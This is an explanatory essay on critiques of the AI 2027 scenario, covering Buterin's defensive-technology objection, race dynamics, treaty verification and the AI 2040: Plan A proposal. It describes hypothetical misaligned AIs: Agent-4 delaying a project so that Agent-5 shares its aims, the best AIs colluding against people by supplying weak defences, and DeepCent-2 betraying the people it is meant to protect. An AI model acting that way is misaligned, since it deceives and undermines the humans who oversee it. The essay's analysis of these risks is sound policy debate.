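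Gatlen's doubts about Agent-4 could matter more for the lead. Agent-4 has about a month to make Agent-5 share its aims, and it might delay the project if it weren't confident of succeeding. Gatlen gives a 21% chance that Agent-4 would be confident enough, and a 58% chance of a delay of three months or more if it weren't. Together, these imply a 46% chance of a delay at least as long as OpenBrain's lead in November. The probabilities are only Gatlen's intuitions, but they illustrate that a misaligned AI could slow the leading project even if its owners voted to race.

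### Whether people could defend themselves

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection in *My response to AI 2027*. He thinks the scenario implicitly assumes that the leading AI will quickly gain "godlike economic and destructive powers". His counterarguments rely mainly on defensive technology, which could also improve as AI advances. A large lead in AI would then be less dangerous, because a weaker side wouldn't have to match its opponent's best AI if it could block the attacks that matter.

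Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly than in the scenario, and says his arguments become stronger the longer it takes. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, a small lead becomes larger. For example, if power doubles every six months, an AI three months behind always has about 71% of the leader's power. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lag leaves it with 12.5%.

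Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong the next day as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and replied in the comments. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, Kokotajlo agreed that a longer timeline could let people produce more defensive technology. He also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario.

AIs would probably develop the defences too, which is a larger problem for Buterin's argument. In the race ending, the best AIs are working together against people, so they could supply weak defences or none. His argument would be stronger in a world with many competing AIs, at least some of them trustworthy. Having China in a close second place isn't enough to create that world. In both endings, DeepCent-2 is close enough to bargain with the American AI, and it betrays the people it is supposed to protect.

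### Whether the story makes racing look inevitable

A forecast of an arms race could encourage one by making it seem inevitable. The five authors wrote in a footnote that they were emphatically not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events they described wouldn't happen. A participant in *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027* quotes this footnote and adds that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. The reply is that Kokotajlo could have disagreed with OpenAI about safety while keeping most of its other assumptions.

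The race in AI 2027 is not inevitable, since the committee is split 6–4 and China offers to pause a month later. But it continues even in the slowdown ending. In December 2027, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, and the two governments choose none of them. In April 2028, some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, but the company refuses because DeepCent is so close. In both endings, the countries make peace only after superintelligence has arrived.

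The AI Futures Project attributes this failure mainly to politics, since neither side wants to appear to give in, but it may underestimate the technical problem. It argues that if both countries switched off their AI chips, a country that secretly kept 5% of its previous compute could do research only about 5% as fast as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for a company with a tenth of its compute, extended to a twentieth, implies research at 30% of the previous speed. A cheating country would then make almost four months' worth of progress in a year instead of less than three weeks' worth. That could give it a significant lead, so a treaty would need either very good inspections or enough permitted research to keep hidden projects from getting ahead.

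In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario led by Larsen that recommends a policy instead of making a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it assumes the US government follows the project's recommendations. In the scenario, the United States and China become extremely open with each other about their AI research, so neither has to race out of fear of what the other is doing. They build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have arrived if they had continued at full speed.

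The ten-year delay is 30 times as long as the one in AI 2027's slowdown ending. OpenBrain could slow down for only a few months because DeepCent kept going. If both countries slow down, neither has to use up a lead, and people have more time to develop the defences that Buterin hopes for. Greater openness would probably also reduce the American lead by spreading research methods, which would make it harder to persuade Washington to accept the plan.

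A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, asked what the plan's downsides would be if AI turned out to advance slowly. The reader guessed that preparing for superintelligence unnecessarily would be a smaller mistake than failing to prepare for it.

Kokotajlo regrets that in *AI 2040* the United States passes only minor AI laws until it reaches a deal with China. He now thinks it would be more realistic to introduce serious regulation at home first. He expects China to be more willing to make a deal if Americans have already adopted a good version of the rules, whereas China hawks argue that the United States can't restrict its companies until it knows that China will do the same. He was encouraged by a petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies, who wanted the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. He says OpenAI and Anthropic more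 or less endorsed the petition.
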